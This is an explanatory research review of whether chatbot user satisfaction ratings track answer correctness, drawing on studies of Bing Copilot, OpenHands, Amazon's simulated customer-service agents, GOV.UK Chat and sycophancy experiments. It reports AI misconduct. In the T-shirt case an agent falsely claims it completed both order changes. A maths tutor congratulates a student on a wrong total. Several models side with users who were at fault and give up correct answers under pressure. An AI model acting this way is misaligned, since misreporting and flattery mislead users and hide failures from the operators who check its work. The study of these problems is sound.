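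How satisfied users appear also depends on which kind of feedback the operator counts. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compared a week of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the praise and complaints that users typed into the conversation. The ratings leaned positive, while the typed comments leaned negative.

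Chen and colleagues checked for self-selection by comparing rated and unrated sessions on 15 features. Raters had sent more messages, but the other differences were small, and the researchers concluded that users who don't leave ratings probably run into similar problems. That is reassuring, but the comparison covers only logged data. Two people can have nearly identical sessions and feel differently about them, and the person with stronger feelings may be more likely to rate.

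Even the trend in approval can mislead. If a redesign made the thumbs-up button easier to find, and satisfied users in the worked example began rating 2% of the time instead of 1%, approval would rise from 50% to 67% with no change in satisfaction.

### Estimating satisfaction when nobody rated

The simplest way to assess unrated conversations is to look for emotion in users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model label each follow-up message to Cider Chat on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, together providing over 13 times as many signals as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers used another prompt to separate them from the developer's own words. The labels matched those of human annotators 75% of the time. But a third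 of conversations had no follow-up to label because they contained only one user message.

Microsoft's SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), the method that Lin and colleagues introduced, instead learns from rated conversations what satisfaction looks like on a particular service:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that ended in a thumbs up or down and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
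2. It condenses the lists into ten signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and follow-up questions, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as repeating a question or pointing out errors.
3. In each new conversation, it looks for all twenty signs. It gives a sign 0 if it is absent, and otherwise a score from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user's satisfaction.

The overall score is the points for signs of satisfaction minus the points for signs of dissatisfaction. A user who says thanks (7) and asks a follow-up question (4), but had to repeat the first question (6), gets 7 + 4 − 6 = 5, which counts as mildly satisfied.

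SPUR learned its signs for Bing Copilot from about 400 rated conversations. It then predicted other users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. GPT-4 without the list of signs scored 68.3. A statistical model that used only an embedding of the conversation scored 73.3 and needed far less computation, so SPUR's main advantage may be that it gives the operator reasons.

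SPUR's signs don't transfer well between services. On three task-oriented systems, including one for bookings, Lin and colleagues found that relearning the signs raised F1 by an average of 13% compared with reusing those learned from Copilot. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) retested SPUR on the same three systems with a neutral category added, and most of its scores were below 50. The test was harsh because the original method had no such category, but many real users are neither pleased nor annoyed. *CAUSE* notes that benchmarks for such systems consist mostly of satisfied users, so it is hard to tell how well any method finds dissatisfied ones.

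Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, took a different route at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, partly because a long session can mean either immersion or confusion. Their system is a probe, which reads a language model's activations instead of asking it to write a verdict. It gives the model the same conversation and marking scheme twice, once followed by the score 5 and once by the score 1, and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

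*v* = *h*(conversation, 5) − *h*(conversation, 1)

The topic and wording are the same both times, so their effects largely cancel out, and what remains mostly reflects how well each score fits. A regression then converts *v* into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on 700 expert-scored sessions and gave extra weight to the extreme scores, because most sessions scored near the middle.

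BoRP's agreement with the experts was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model that wrote out its scores, reached 0.73. A smaller version of BoRP also reached 0.73 and cost about $4 per 100,000 sessions, compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max, so scoring every conversation becomes affordable. But Sun and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the user writes only one message. The scores reflect what experts thought of a session, which may differ from how the user felt.

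For OpenHands, Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on 1,747 sessions that users had rated. It uses the same 15 features as their comparison of users who left ratings with users who didn't, including the user's tone, the type of task and whether the agent pushed code (sent finished work to a shared store). The best version was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings and were off by an average of one star on a five-star scale. Three language models given the whole session did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23 and average errors of 1.7 to 2.1 stars. They generally predicted lower ratings than users gave. Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ratings, too little to tell whether a particular user was satisfied.

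| Method | What it uses | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels, Cider Chat | Follow-up messages | Annotators | 75% agreement |
| SPUR, Bing Copilot | The conversation and 20 learned signs | Users' thumbs | F1 of 75.4 |
| BoRP, Alibaba | A model's activations | Experts' scores | Alpha of 0.80 |
| Random forest, OpenHands | 15 features of the session | Users' star ratings | Correlation of 0.29 |

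The results use different measures, so they can't be ranked. But annotators, experts and software all work from the transcript, while users also know what they wanted and whether they got it. An operator should therefore check any of these methods against its own users' ratings before relying on it.

Chen and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to combine the predictions with the real ratings and compare versions of their agent. They report margins of error almost 40% narrower, which is more than the method should achieve. At best, it multiplies the margin by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. A correlation of 0.29 would therefore narrow the margin by about 4%, and a 40% cut would need a correlation of about 0.8. The predictor may have been trained on some of the same ratings, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The method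 also cannot remove self-selection bias, because it needs a random sample of ratings.

### Predicting a reaction before it happens

Language models did no better than a trivial rule in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a deep-research tool that searches scientific papers and writes a long report tailored to each user. The tool first wrote a profile of the user's interests, then proposed ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on a particular topic.

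In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers made 1,044 judgments of the profiles, the proposals and how well the reports followed them. They were satisfied 73% of the time. When they disliked a proposal, their most common complaint was that it was too narrow.

Four language models then predicted which outputs the participants had liked. The models had the same background material as the participants and six worked examples. For every disliked output, the test included two that the same person had liked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

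This doesn't contradict the results for SPUR or BoRP, because those methods can use what users wrote after reading the answer. Balepur and colleagues' judges had to predict a particular person's taste without seeing any reaction. The test was also deliberately hard, since one of the two liked outputs resembled the disliked one in style. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, or models trained on more data, might do better.

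An operator faces much the same problem with every user who asks one question and leaves, which happened in a third of the Cider Chat conversations. An automated satisfaction score for such a user is probably closer to a guess about the average person than a measurement of that user's reaction. Even with longer conversations, most methods learn one standard for everybody. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this tends to suppress the preferences of minorities.

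### Are complaints in conversation too noisy to use?

Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from the feedback users give while they chat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in about 100 public conversations and counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, saying an answer is wrong, correcting it, and asking for something it left out. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

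Liu and colleagues consider user feedback a noisy basis for improving a model. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to find feedback automatically, identified only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback. Praise was also a poor guide to quality, since some users praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite thousands of answers that had drawn negative feedback, once using the user's feedback message and once using only the original question. They trained two small models on each set of rewrites, using conversations from two public collections, which gave four comparisons. Training on the rewrites that used the feedback gave better results than training on the others in three of the four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse results in all four on a test of longer and harder questions.

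Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that much of this feedback expresses personal preferences. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and a vegan one would be no better for most other people who ask. They had a language model keep only the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which left 47.9% of it. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. Models given the remaining complaints fixed many more of the problems users had raised.

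They also blame automated judges, which often scored the unfixed answer higher, for making feedback look useless. Liu and colleagues' data partly support this. They compared the two kinds of rewrite using a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would. In one of the collections, the rewrite that used the feedback won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original question, but 48% when it was also given the user's complaint. Even 48% is no better than a draw, which suggests that leaving out the complaint was not the only problem. Personal preferences may explain some of the rest, although neither team tested this by training a model on the filtered feedback alone.

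The dispute matters less for monitoring than for training. An operator looking for faulty answers can start with the complaints even if half of them are about personal taste, because a person can read each one and decide whether the answer was faulty. But counting every complaint as a fault would, in that case, roughly double the apparent number of faults. The complaints that the filter removes can also be useful. If many people who ask for a pasta recipe go on to say that they are vegan, the chatbot could ask about diet first.

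## Do satisfied users get correct answers?

Satisfied users may well have received wrong answers. In one test where software checked the outcomes, conversations that people rated as satisfying failed as often as the others. Satisfaction probably matches correctness more closely when users can see a mistake before rating the conversation, such as when a program crashes.

### Checking the database after the conversation

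*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, measured satisfaction and correctness on the same conversations. It used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the model being tested plays the agent, which can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the database is in the state the task required.

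In one conversation, a customer asked the shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple V-neck. The agent told him it had made both changes, and he left satisfied, but it had missed one of the orders. The conversation failed the test, although the agent had got 12 of 13 actions right.

Three people independently rated 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer would have seen and were told to rate how it felt to be served. They gave the T-shirt conversation 5.5. Bodhwani and colleagues counted any conversation rated 5 or higher as satisfying.

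| Panel's rating | Task succeeded | Task failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% failure rate among satisfying conversations means little without the failure rate for all conversations, known as the base rate. Satisfaction would have been a useful sign of success if the base rate had been 90%, or a warning if it had been 20%. The base rate was 57.3%. Of the 40 satisfying conversations, 23 failed, and about 22.9 (40 × 57.3%) would be expected to fail if ratings had nothing to do with success.

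With only 40 satisfying conversations, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the table alone can't rule out a moderate link. The correlation between rating and success is stronger evidence because it uses the full range of ratings. It was −0.15, with a margin of error from roughly −0.30 to 0.01, which leaves little room for a useful positive link in this sample. The panel's ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and whether they would return were no better at predicting success.

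### Where the 150 conversations came from

The panel's conversations appear to come from 12 versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than from the 25 agents in the study's main comparison. The researchers deliberately impaired four of the versions, for example by cutting their replies short. They also chose the sample to cover different kinds of conversation, so 57.3% is not the failure rate of any real service.

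The raters partly noticed the impairment, giving the impaired versions an average rating of about 3.3 and the others 4.2. Since the impaired versions failed nearly every task, this difference should have produced a positive correlation between satisfaction and success. The overall correlation was slightly negative, so the raters probably rated failures higher than successes among the eight working versions.

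One possible explanation is that a good agent sometimes has to refuse requests. A customer who gets a refund that the rules forbid will be happier than one who is correctly turned down. If so, the result applies best to services that often have to refuse requests, and less well to a chatbot that only gives information.

Raters could miss even a complete failure. One impaired version stopped every conversation after six steps and completed no tasks, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the twelve.

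### What a judge gains from seeing the tool calls

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models rate the conversations. A model playing an ordinary shopper rated them using only the dialogue. An automated judge was also given the task and the agent's tool calls (its instructions to look up or change records), and scored whether the agent had followed the rules and solved the problem. The table compares each set of ratings with the base rate. The 68% is calculated from an average success rate of 32%.

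| Who approved | Conversations | Failed, among those approved | Failed, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 150, from 12 versions of one model | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model playing a shopper | About 3,700, from 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model playing a shopper | 216 shop tasks, from the 12 versions | 52.9% | 68% |
| Judge with tool calls | About 3,700, from 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| Judge with tool calls | The panel's 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |

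Accepting only conversations that the judge approved halved the failure rate across the 25 agents, but reduced it by only about a sixth on the panel's conversations. The judge also did not always use the tool calls well, even though it had access to them. For example, it gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success. That fits the results from the human panel but is too strong for the model playing a shopper. Conversations the model rated as satisfying failed less often than average in both rows, by 7.5 and 15 percentage points. But when the researchers used the full scale of its ratings to tell successes from failures across the 25 agents, the ratings did no better than chance.

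Crude checks on the log would not have found most of the failures. Of 1,485 failed conversations in the main comparison, 96.5% ended normally.

### Ranking agents is easier than judging conversations

The judge with tool calls ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the database checks did, with a correlation of 0.94. Mistakes on individual conversations largely averaged out, and the agents' success rates ranged widely, from 28% to 87%.

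Teams more often need to choose between two versions of similar quality than between an agent that succeeds 28% of the time and one that succeeds 87% of the time. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the one with the lower rate in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. The margin of error on that 31% runs from 11.6% to 50%, the rate that random choice would give. When the gap was wider, the judge preferred the less successful agent less than 1% of the time.

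Some of those 27 choices may have been correct, because the measured success rates have margins of error. For two typical agents, the difference between the rates is uncertain by roughly 8 to 11 points. Averaging four judges left the 31% error rate unchanged, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Letting the judge decline to choose when the scores were too close cut the error rate to about 15%, but it then gave no verdict on more than half of the close pairs.

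Simulated satisfaction was a worse guide to which agent was better. Even when success rates differed by 10 points or more, the model playing a shopper preferred the less successful agent about 10% of the time. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got a slightly higher average satisfaction score than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (5.60 versus 5.56), although it succeeded at 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 succeeded at 77%.

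### High marks for a wrong maths lesson

Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in conversations with maths tutors. Of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) ended with a wrong answer. In one conversation rated 10 out of 10, the question was how many passes are made if each of 11 players passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330 and congratulated the student.

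This result shows that people can be very satisfied with a wrong lesson. It does not show whether satisfied students were more likely than others to have received a correct lesson, because the researchers don't report the overall failure rate. Across the 50 conversations in the sample, that rate could have been anywhere from 24%, if all the lower-rated lessons were right, to 62%, if they were all wrong.

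### Would real customers have noticed?

The raters in the Amazon study were observers with no order to check and no stake in the outcome, and the customers they read about were played by language models. Bodhwani and colleagues gave these customers six personalities, from courteous to rude, and the personality affected the satisfaction scores the model gave as a shopper. Anxious customers and hard bargainers both got what they needed 38% of the time, but their satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points.

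Real customers may base their ratings more on whether they got help. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between customers' own ratings and a model's predictions from the transcripts. After reading the conversations where the two differed most, the researchers concluded that the model had mostly responded to the assistant's poise and not to whether the customer's problem was resolved. An observer who reads only the transcript could make the same mistake. If so, the Amazon panel would understate how closely real satisfaction follows success.

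People can also recognise some errors in the text itself. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 participants each rated 18 prewritten responses. Each question had a correct answer and a false one, plus a refusal for participants whose chatbot sometimes refused. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

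Participants here were somewhat more satisfied with correct answers than with false ones, but a false answer still satisfied them more than no answer. A chatbot that can't find the right answer will therefore tend to get a higher satisfaction score by guessing than by refusing. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also rated the chatbot's answers no more accurate when it sometimes refused.

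Satisfaction and success can also rise together without users noticing whether they have succeeded. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people used a chatbot to help them find an embassy on a map. Users of a friendly version were more satisfied than users of a curt one, and more of them found the embassy. But the friendly version's style, which included repeating directions when someone seemed confused, could have caused both results. People who got written directions and no chatbot succeeded most often.

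### What happened to GOV.UK Chat's scores

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes a 2023 pilot of the UK government's chatbot. Just under 65% of users surveyed after the pilot were satisfied, and nearly 70% found the answers useful. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that they were not accurate enough for a government website.

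A much larger web pilot began in November 2024, and an app pilot followed in October 2025. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the survey of app users, 64% were satisfied and 73% found the chatbot useful.

The surveys are too small to confirm the apparent result that the share of inaccurate answers more than halved while users were no happier. For a share *p* of *n* responses, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

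| Survey | Responses | Satisfied | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pilot | 157 | Just under 65% | ±7.5 points | 57% to 72% |
| 2025 app pilot | 45 | 64% | ±14 points | 50% to 78% |

The difference between the surveys has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the change in satisfaction could have been anything from a 17-point fall to a 15-point rise. A 15-point rise would be about as large as the 14-point gain in accuracy. To establish that satisfaction had changed by no more than about 5 points, GDS would have needed roughly 700 responses to each survey, even if both had shown the same satisfaction rate.

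More responses would not have made the two groups comparable. One group used an early prototype in 2023, when few people had tried a chatbot like it, and the other used a phone app two years later, when people may have expected more. Those who answered the surveys may also have differed from those who did not, including in the app pilot, where 641 people had access to the chatbot.

Slower answers could also have hidden an effect of accuracy on satisfaction. Newer models were more capable but slower, and answers took 10.7 seconds on average. In a study with 144 participants, GDS found that satisfaction increased when it simulated faster answers. Users might have valued the better answers but disliked the longer wait, leaving the overall score about the same.

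GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question. A user who needed only that part could reasonably have been satisfied, so a satisfied rating for an "inaccurate" answer does not always mean the user was misled.

The web pilot came closer to showing whether satisfied users get correct answers. GDS analysed 576 surveys and reviewed the 2,135 questions respondents had asked. If experts had marked the answers to those questions, GDS could have compared the satisfaction of users who got right answers with that of users who got wrong ones, but its summary of the findings doesn't include this comparison.

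Later announcements don't fill the gap. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which marked the official launch in May, reported over 7,800 users since March and the "same level of performance" as in the pilot, but gave no new satisfaction score. In August, its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) added that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected, but gave no figures for accuracy or satisfaction.

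### What users believed about its accuracy

The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three misunderstandings about accuracy among people who used early versions of the chatbot. Some thought an answer would be inaccurate only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Still others believed they would spot any errors.

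The last belief is a particular problem for satisfaction surveys. Someone who expects to notice errors will treat not noticing any as evidence that the answer is right. But people usually ask a government chatbot about a rule because they don't know it, so they are poorly placed to notice a wrong answer.

GDS redesigned the chatbot's introduction to explain that the chatbot could state false information confidently. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate. This was more than in earlier tests, although GDS had asked about it slightly differently in those. Even participants who understood the warning could not tell from it which answers were wrong.

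### Nearly equal scores for different chatbots

Ratings of competing products are also hard to interpret. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports 388 survey responses collected in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Users gave Claude an average of 3.80 out of 5, ChatGPT 3.78 and DeepSeek 3.78. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so the survey could have missed true differences of about a third of a point.

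The survey did not measure whether the three chatbots' answers were correct, so their similar scores don't show that they were equally accurate. When asked what frustrated them most, 22.4% of the users who answered mentioned false or invented information, more than any other problem, though they could only report errors they had noticed.

Ratings varied more with users' chatbot history than with the product they were rating. People whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the 0.85-point gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the seven chatbots in the survey. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as what they used ChatGPT for, but it seems unlikely that ChatGPT was that much less accurate for people who had started with another chatbot.

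### When users can see the mistake

User satisfaction seems most likely to reflect correctness in programming, because code often fails visibly. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people with little programming experience used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. When its code displayed nothing, they noticed and complained. One told it that the code "didn't show the preview appropriately". But more than half of the participants said that Copilot wrote so much code at a time that they struggled to tell whether it had done what they wanted.

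The website *BigCodeArena* (2025) runs two models' programs and shows people what each one does before they vote for the better one. Its makers present these votes as more reliable than votes on code alone, but the votes still measure more than correctness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which reanalysed 4,731 of the site's conversations, points out that people also consider how readable and efficient the code is and how good the result looks. For 41% of model pairs, the votes were so evenly split that it would take more than 300 votes to tell reliably which model people preferred.

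None of these studies measured how often satisfied programmers had working code, so the link is plausible but not established. A program can also run and still be wrong. For example, a payroll script that calculates overtime at the normal rate will produce a neat table of wages with no error message.

What seems to matter is whether the user sees the result before giving a rating, and whether the particular error shows up in it. The subject matters less. The same request can produce errors of both kinds:

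| Request | Error the user would probably notice at once | Error that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Build a web page | The page is blank | The contact form sends messages to the wrong address |
| Change two T-shirt orders | The agent says it can't find one of them | The agent says it changed both but changed only one |
| Explain a maths problem | The tutor solves a different problem | The tutor makes a mistake in the last step |
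| Find out who can claim a benefit | The answer is about another benefit | The income limit is out of date |

Users may notice hidden errors later, so a follow-up survey would probably measure success better than a thumbs-up at the end of the chat. Sometimes the operator can also show users the result sooner. If the shop had displayed the customer's orders directly from its database, he would probably have noticed the unchanged T-shirt before he left.

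## Why do people approve of wrong answers?

People approve of wrong answers mostly because they believe them. Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they judge the reply by what they can see, such as its length, how sure it sounds and whether it includes links. People also give higher ratings to replies that take their side, perhaps because they like the conclusion.

### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

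In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 5,151 American users of AI to rate a chatbot before and after telling them whether its reply was right. Each participant saw a screenshot of one exchange, about caring for a snake plant, a school physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a right or wrong reply. The wrong physics reply multiplied force by mass instead of dividing by it, and gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. The wrong medical reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

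Participants had to look at the exchange for at least 30 seconds. They then rated the reply's accuracy on a five-point scale. Right replies averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. On the next screen, they learned the truth and were asked again how much they trusted the chatbot and what they thought of it overall.

The paper reports the gaps between ratings of right and wrong replies as effect sizes. An effect size, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. The percentages below convert *d* into the chance that a random person who saw a right reply rated it higher than a random person who saw a wrong one. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves of equal width, that chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result of 50% would mean that ratings were unrelated to whether the reply was right.

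| Rating | *d* before the reveal | Right reply rated higher | *d* after the reveal | Right reply rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.16 | 55% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Trust | 0.08 | 52% | 1.94 | 91% |
| Overall impression | 0.12 | 53% | 2.40 | 95% |

A thumbs-up at the end of a chat is like the ratings participants gave before the error was revealed. At that point, the effect size for trust was about 4% of its later size. We would expect roughly that result if one participant in 25 recognised the error and the rest noticed nothing, but also if every participant was very slightly suspicious.

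Among participants whose screenshot included a sign of how confident the chatbot was, Warren and colleagues found no evidence that the accuracy gap depended on the topic, even though some of these errors should have been easier to catch than others. Anyone who remembers the formula can spot the physics mistake, for example, but few people know the dose of labetalol by heart. People did rate medical replies as less accurate, but they did so whether the replies were right or wrong.

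The participants did not need the answers to water a real plant or fill a real prescription. A real patient would have more reason to check the dose and could compare it with the label on the packet. In the same team's survey of 1,000 American AI users, 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, so people do find some errors. But their most common check was to look for more information online, which the operator can't see and users may do after rating the answer. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, much like the GOV.UK Chat users who expected to spot any errors.

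### Longer explanations and surer wording

Readers who can't check the facts may judge an answer by its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much explanations help people judge answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and each model explained its answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it computes while producing text.

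Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants assigned the higher probability to the right one 59% to 60% of the time. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained usable information about their reliability that readers weren't getting from the explanations.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three openings: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about 9 words, gave the answer and the level of certainty but no reasons. Participants became more confident in an answer with each step up in length or stated certainty, but they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong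 one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference small enough to be chance.

A long explanation is a poor reason to trust a language model's answer, though it is normally sensible to trust a person who can give one, because people who can explain an answer at length tend to know the subject. In this experiment, the model picked an answer first and then explained it on request, and it would presumably have done the same for any other answer.

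Steyvers and colleagues also found that people generally overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. This is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence. As a result, only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and participants used to easier questions would guess too high. The effects of length and wording don't have this problem, since the researchers varied both across the same questions. The models are old, but there is little reason to think people now read explanations differently.

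Warren and colleagues' larger experiment also supports this. They marked replies as high or low confidence regardless of whether the replies were right. These markings changed participants' accuracy ratings as much as correctness did. Participants rated high-confidence replies 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence replies 3.62, and they rated right replies 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

### Links that don't support the claim

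People voting on answers to their own questions also seem to favor longer answers, and they favor citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a public website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two answers from anonymous chatbots with web search.

To estimate what voters reward, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which converts wins and losses into scores, and added features of the answers to it:

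probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *βx*))

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the two chatbots' general scores, *x* is A's normalised lead over B on a feature such as length, and *β* is how strongly that feature affects votes. For length, *β* was 0.33, so if two chatbots are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in length gives the longer answer a 58% chance of winning. *β* was less than half as large for questions that only needed a fact looked up, so voters cared less about length when they wanted a short answer.

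The researchers then examined the citations in about 800 conversations. Software split each answer into claims, fetched the page cited for each claim, and used a language model to mark whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

| Citations in the answer | *β* | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Page supports the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Page is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |
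| Page contradicts the claim | No significant effect | – |

Voters apparently gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant link as for a useful one. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed gave a possible reason, saying that a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research". Another said she would click on a source but probably wouldn't check the information if she was in a rush.

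But an irrelevant link doesn't make a claim false. Miroyan and colleagues read such cases and found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and inferences that went slightly beyond the cited page. Some of those claims were probably true. The votes therefore show that people approve of unsupported answers, but not necessarily that they approve of wrong ones.

The researchers also stress that their analysis shows only a correlation. Longer answers have room for more links of every kind, and a chatbot that cites a lot may be better in ways that the model doesn't capture. Warren and colleagues' experiment provides a check because it randomly assigned who saw source icons under the reply. Replies with only source icons got the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but the differences between designs were too small to rule out chance. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't click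 on the sources, so real links might have a larger effect. Still, the effect of citations on approval is probably smaller than it appears from the votes alone.

Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. They don't necessarily prefer less reliable sources, since many asked about recent events, for which a long encyclopaedia article can be a poor source.

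### Replies that take the user's side

Agreement raises ratings in a different way, because users can recognize it without knowing the facts. A model that agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in advice about personal conflicts. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. The strangers had blamed the writer of each post, but 11 language models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

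The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the chatbot took the participant's side. Most ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

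| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants' opinions of their own conduct changed about twice as much or more than their opinions of the reply did. An operator who saw only the quality ratings in the live chat would notice a half-point gain and miss the larger effect. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

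The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but it provides the least evidence about wrong answers because nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own quarrels. Outsiders had judged who was at fault in the imagined quarrels, though only on a Reddit forum.

A more serious difficulty is that the researchers compared flattery with condemnation. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that one chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would probably rate an adviser poorly if it condemned them whatever they said. The gap in ratings therefore reflects both a liking for flattery and a dislike of unfair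 criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies for approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026) did include an ordinary chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They also tested each version on factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

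| Version | Right answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective: judge claims on their merits | 81.9% |
| Ordinary: no special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

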